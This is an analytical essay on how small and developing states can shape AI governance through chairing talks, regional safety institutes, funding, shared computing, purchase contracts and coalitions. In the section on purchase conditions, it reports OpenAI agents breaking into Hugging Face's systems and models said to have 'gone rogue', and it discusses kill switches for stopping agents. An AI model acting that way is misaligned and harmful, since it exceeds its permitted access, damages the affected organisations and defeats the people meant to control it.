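Slovakia took a cheaper approach by chairing meetings. According to the playbook, it presided when the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and led the working group that updated them in 2024. It now co-chairs, with India, the partnership that brings together the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. A good chair decides whose draft to discuss first and when a compromise is ready, and a country can do this without owning AI chips. Large countries often accept a small country as chair because it seems harmless. For example, Costa Rica co-led the UN talks on the scientific panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue.

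But a country that chairs is supposed to be neutral, so it has to hold back its own demands. The playbook credits Slovakia with building consensus but doesn't identify any passage that Slovakia changed. And Slovakia could chair at the OECD only because it is a member, which Barbados is not.

### One African institute instead of 54

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. Africa had some computer security incident response teams, but none had an AI safety office. Others had already called for an institute or for a task force under the African AI Council. Orembo was still proposing a regional institute after the Geneva dialogue in July 2026.

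Much of the case for a single African institute is about staff and money. Suppose a useful institute needs at least 20 specialists and $3 million a year. Fifty-four institutes, one for each African country, would need $162 million a year and 1,080 specialists, more than the continent can spare. One shared institute with 100 specialists might cost $15 million a year. It could test a model in Hausa once for Nigeria, Niger and Ghana together. It would also be in a better position to ask companies for early access to models, because an agreement covering 1.5 billion people would be worth their time in a way that one with Eswatini alone probably wouldn't.

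Segun and colleagues also give a historical reason for African countries to act together. Foreign powers have repeatedly undermined these countries' sovereignty, and the African Union exists partly to let them speak jointly. The researchers see AI as another field where, without a joint position, outside governments and companies would deal with each country separately.

A regional institute would be weakest at assessing deployment risk. Specialists in Addis Ababa would not know how a clinic in Lesotho uses its chatbot, so each country would still need a few people to write questions, check answers and hear complaints. The institute could design the tests and negotiate with the companies. It would answer to the African Union's member governments, which might not welcome criticism of projects such as Uganda's facial recognition cameras. Without its own board and a right to publish, it could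 end up testing only foreign companies.

The African Union's record with shared institutions is mixed. It launched the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention in 2017, which within a few years was helping governments jointly buy Covid-19 tests and vaccines. The African Medicines Agency has taken much longer to set up. Leaders adopted its treaty in 2019, enough countries had ratified it by late 2021 for it to take effect, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. An AI institute started now on the same timetable would get a director in about 2032. The disease agency is the better model because it didn't have to wait for a treaty.

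Southeast Asia has gone further. Malaysia set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. According to Digital Watch, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi session that the work had to continue when governments changed, and that standards without enforcement would be strong only on paper. A network is easier to start than an institute because each member keeps its own staff, but that also means it has less to offer a member with no staff.

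In the Caribbean, the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian wants countries to pool technical expertise but keep national control over critical decisions, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Countries could do both. For example, a shared team might find that a hurricane forecasting tool does badly on small islands, and each government could then decide for itself whether to use it. It would be harder to agree on who decides what the team tests first.

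### The fund and the shared chips

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and the like in developing countries. He called this less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to UN India (2026). (That is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year, but there are several.)

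The sum is small for the task. Split equally among the 134 countries of the Group of 77, it would give each a single payment of about $22 million. It would last between three and about eight and a half years at the yearly cost the UN's advisory body estimated.

So far the fund is only a target. Guterres named no donors in New Delhi, and nine months later in Bridgetown it was still a proposal, as allAfrica reported. No public record shows that any government has paid into it. Governments did agree to form a network for exchanging help with AI skills, which costs them much less. In July the South Centre (2026) had asked the Geneva dialogue for funded commitments and measurable progress.

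Even a funding pledge would not guarantee payment. In 2014 the United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries deal with climate change. Barack Obama's government had paid $1 billion of it by January 2017, and Donald Trump's first administration paid nothing more. A ministry that hired AI testers relying on a similar pledge would have to let them go if the money stopped and it had no other funds.

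Incident response teams would be among the most useful things to fund, and they would be cheap. Global Issues reported that low-income countries have only six, against 500 in high-income countries. High-income countries have about twice as many people, so they have around 40 times as many teams per person. At least 19 low-income countries have no team. If a small national team costs $2 million a year, giving one to each of those 19 would cost $38 million a year, little more than 1% of the fund's target. If an AI agent broke into a bank, such a team could help find which accounts it had used and shut them down.

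Participants in Bridgetown asked for regional pools of chips instead, Xinhua reported. At about $35,000 a chip, the price xAI paid for its Colossus supercomputer, a pool of 1,000 chips would cost about $35 million. A pool that size would be far too small to train a frontier model but plenty for testing models and adapting open ones.

The chips would then need about 1.5 megawatts of power. At $0.30 a kilowatt-hour, a typical price in the Caribbean, the electricity would cost almost $4 million a year. Donors tend to prefer giving equipment, which is more visible, to paying for the electricity to run it. A region could put its chips in a country where power is cheaper, but that country's courts and police would then have authority over all of them, and patient data might have to cross a border to reach them.

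Small states could instead borrow existing computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), based on a workshop of experts from the global North and South, proposed that India's national supercomputers become a hub for other developing countries. India would host multilingual models, distribute computing credits and train government teams. The experts wanted the New Delhi summit to commit its signatories to open models and culturally representative data, but the declaration only encouraged open-source applications. They also asked for a report on the benefits and harms of AI in these countries. The declaration took note of a collection of successful uses but named no particular harm.

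### Conditions of purchase

Asked in Bridgetown about an emergency "kill switch" for her government, Mottley said a buyer should make it a condition of sale that "I'm capable of saying, that's it. No more," allAfrica reported. Her proposal needs no donor. It addresses how to stop a model, which is a separate problem from making the developer pay for the damage.

A bank that uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, can already stop using it by canceling the secret key that identifies the bank's software to the developer. An agent is harder to stop because it may also have logins to the bank's email and payment systems. The bank has to cancel each login and check whether the agent created new ones, and it cannot recover payments that have already gone out.

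The bank must then manage without the model. If the model was screening transactions for fraud, the bank loses its fraud checks as soon as it switches the model off. It needs a second system or staff who remember how to do the work by hand, and it needs to practise the change.

A contract can make this easier by letting the buyer stop without paying for the rest of the term, and by requiring the seller to return the buyer's data and hand over a record of what the agent did. But it binds only the parties who signed it.

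| Situation | Who can stop the model | What a condition of sale would add |
|---|---|---|
| A bank uses a hosted model | The bank or the developer | No penalty for stopping; records of what happened |
| A hotel's booking software contains a model the hotel did not choose | The software supplier or the developer | A duty to tell the hotel which model it is, and a way to turn it off |
| A bank runs an open model on its own computers | The bank | Very little |
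| Someone else's agent attacks the bank | Whoever runs the agent, or the developer if it hosts the model | Nothing |

The last row describes the case Mottley had to answer. Hugging Face had not bought the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so it could not stop them by cancelling a purchase. Barbados could pass a law ordering a developer to cut off an agent attacking from abroad, but it would depend on the developer to obey. Blocking the company's service in Barbados would not help much either, since the attack could come through computers in any country.

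A buyer also has the opposite worry, that someone else will cut it off, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to argue against talk of a "kill switch", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears*. "There is no government 'magic button,'" his cable read. Whether or not such a button exists, Washington didn't need one in June, because Anthropic obeyed its order. A Barbadian contract could not have overridden that order. The best protection is probably a second model ready to take over, preferably an open one.

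Making the developer pay is mostly a legal problem. Software companies' standard terms often cap their liability to a customer at the past year's fees. A bank that paid $200,000 in fees and lost $5 million could recover at most 4% of its loss. The cap doesn't bind a bank that was never a customer, but that bank has to show that the developer was at fault, and the developer holds most of the evidence. If a criminal had directed the agent, the developer would blame the criminal.

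Even if the bank won in a Barbadian court, it would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment if the developer had no property in Barbados. The American court would first check whether the Barbadian court had jurisdiction over the company. Barbados could avoid some of this with a law that makes developers liable without proof of fault and requires them to hold insurance before they sell there, as many countries do with drivers. It would also have to require companies to keep their agents' records and hand them over after an incident.

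The company might leave. If a tenth of Barbadians each paid $20 a month, it would earn about $6.7 million a year there, and a single claim for $50 million would cost it more than seven years of sales. No sensible company would accept unlimited liability on those terms, so Barbados alone probably couldn't get full compensation. It could plausibly get a right to stop, because the company can already cancel a customer's access and would lose little by promising to do so on request.

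Small states have won unusual contract terms before. Grenada in 2015, and Barbados a few years later, got creditors to accept clauses that pause debt repayments after a natural disaster. In 2023 the World Bank began to offer similar clauses to small states. But Barbados had stopped paying its foreign creditors in 2018, and they accepted the clause while trying to recover their loans. An AI company that has not yet sold anything in Barbados would not have that reason to accept unusual terms.

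Small states would benefit from buying jointly, as the small islands of the Eastern Caribbean have done with medicines since the 1980s. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community have about 19 million people, though more than half are in Haiti, where few can afford a subscription. The group would still be a small customer, but one set of lawyers could draft the terms for every member, including a moderate limit on liability that a company could insure against.

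Larger buyers may get kill switches before small states do. *US Banks Tighten Controls On AI Agents. Emergency 'Kill Switches' Under Review* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that American banks restricted AI agents and began to review emergency switches after the Hugging Face incident. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants a switch before regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Members of Britain's House of Lords want one for powerful systems used in the country, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). If developers build a switch for a big American bank, they can offer it to a bank in Bridgetown at almost no extra cost.

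It matters who controls the switch, though. In July 2026, the Barbadian newspaper Nationnews ran *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, about a plan to let the US government quickly order AI tools shut off if they threaten the public. Such an order could stop an agent that was attacking a bank in Barbados, if the US government chose to act. It could also cut off every Barbadian customer, as the June order did.

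### What Southern civil society groups ask for

Civil society groups cannot vote or withhold purchases, so they try to change what governments ask for. Three days before the Geneva dialogue, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). In it, they make five demands and declare that the present AI order "lacks legitimacy".

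The coalitions' demand furthest from government policy is an end to AI "extractivism", their term for Southern communities supplying badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water to an industry they have no power to shape. DR Congo and South Africa also raised minerals at the UN in September, but both governments were asking for a better deal from mining, while a village that has lost its water to a mine might not want any deal.

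Another demand is for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, all countries must help solve a shared problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more money must do more. Southern governments have relied on this principle in climate talks for decades. Applied to AI, it might mean that the United States and China pay most of the cost of testing and accept the strictest limits on training. It would also strengthen Pakistan's argument that a slowdown should not become a way of keeping others out.

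The coalitions want governments to end corporate impunity throughout the AI industry, including among its data suppliers. Mottley wants to make developers pay, which would partly meet this demand, but Argentina wants to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents, and governments competing for data centres have reason not to speak up. The coalitions' two remaining demands are fairer rules on data and investment in global public computing power.

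Public computing power has come closest to an official proposal, through the regional pools suggested in Bridgetown. But businesses and charities would help provide those pools, so the chips could turn out to be on loan from a company. The New Delhi and Geneva meetings produced no binding duties for companies, and nothing since July suggests that the statement changed any government's position.

More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI development, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Few Southern governments would sign such a call, since most are asking for more AI.

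The coalitions are unelected and do not speak for everyone in the Global South either. But they can criticise a government at home as well as a company abroad, which a ministry's delegates will not do.

### Donors, rivals and head counts

Most of these methods rely on someone else's money or technology. Britain, which chose the subject of the Bletchley summit, also helped pay for the £80 million African programme announced there. Donors can influence research without giving instructions, because researchers who need a grant will notice what previous grants were for. Digital Watch reported that Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wants developing countries to work closely with large technology companies that attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The staff who do this are among the best teachers available, but they work for the companies whose products their students will have to judge. A regional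 institute could protect itself by taking money from several donors and publishing its methods, whatever the results.

Rivalry among Southern governments is as much of a problem. Several African countries would like to host a regional institute or a pool of chips, and each has a reason to delay a plan that favours another. The largest countries can also do well alone. After the June order, India said that Washington had promised it continued access to AI (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). India could ask for that because it has about 1.4 billion people. The promise does not help Barbados, and it removes the most powerful member from any group that might have demanded the same promise for everyone.

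The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests forming coalitions around shared needs rather than along North-South lines. Barbados and Estonia, for example, might both want a clause that lets a bank shut off an AI agent, and Estonia is in the EU, whose market companies can't ignore. But such coalitions tend to form among countries with something to offer, and a low-income country without an incident response team has little to trade.

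Organisers often measure success by attendance, which is easier to count than influence, but even attendance counts can differ. At an event covered in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Both numbers are well below CADE's. People from civil society, universities and industry at the same event asked how the dialogue's organisers had chosen the agenda and what inclusion would require beyond "symbolic participation", questions that can't be settled by counting attendees.

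Bastian, the Bahamian minister, had unusually good access in September as the only government representative on a UN panel about disaster technology. The panel also included Google DeepMind, whose AI forecasts hurricanes. The Tribune reported that Bastian asked for small states to help design such tools from the start, rather than join once others have finished them. It reported no promise from the company in return.
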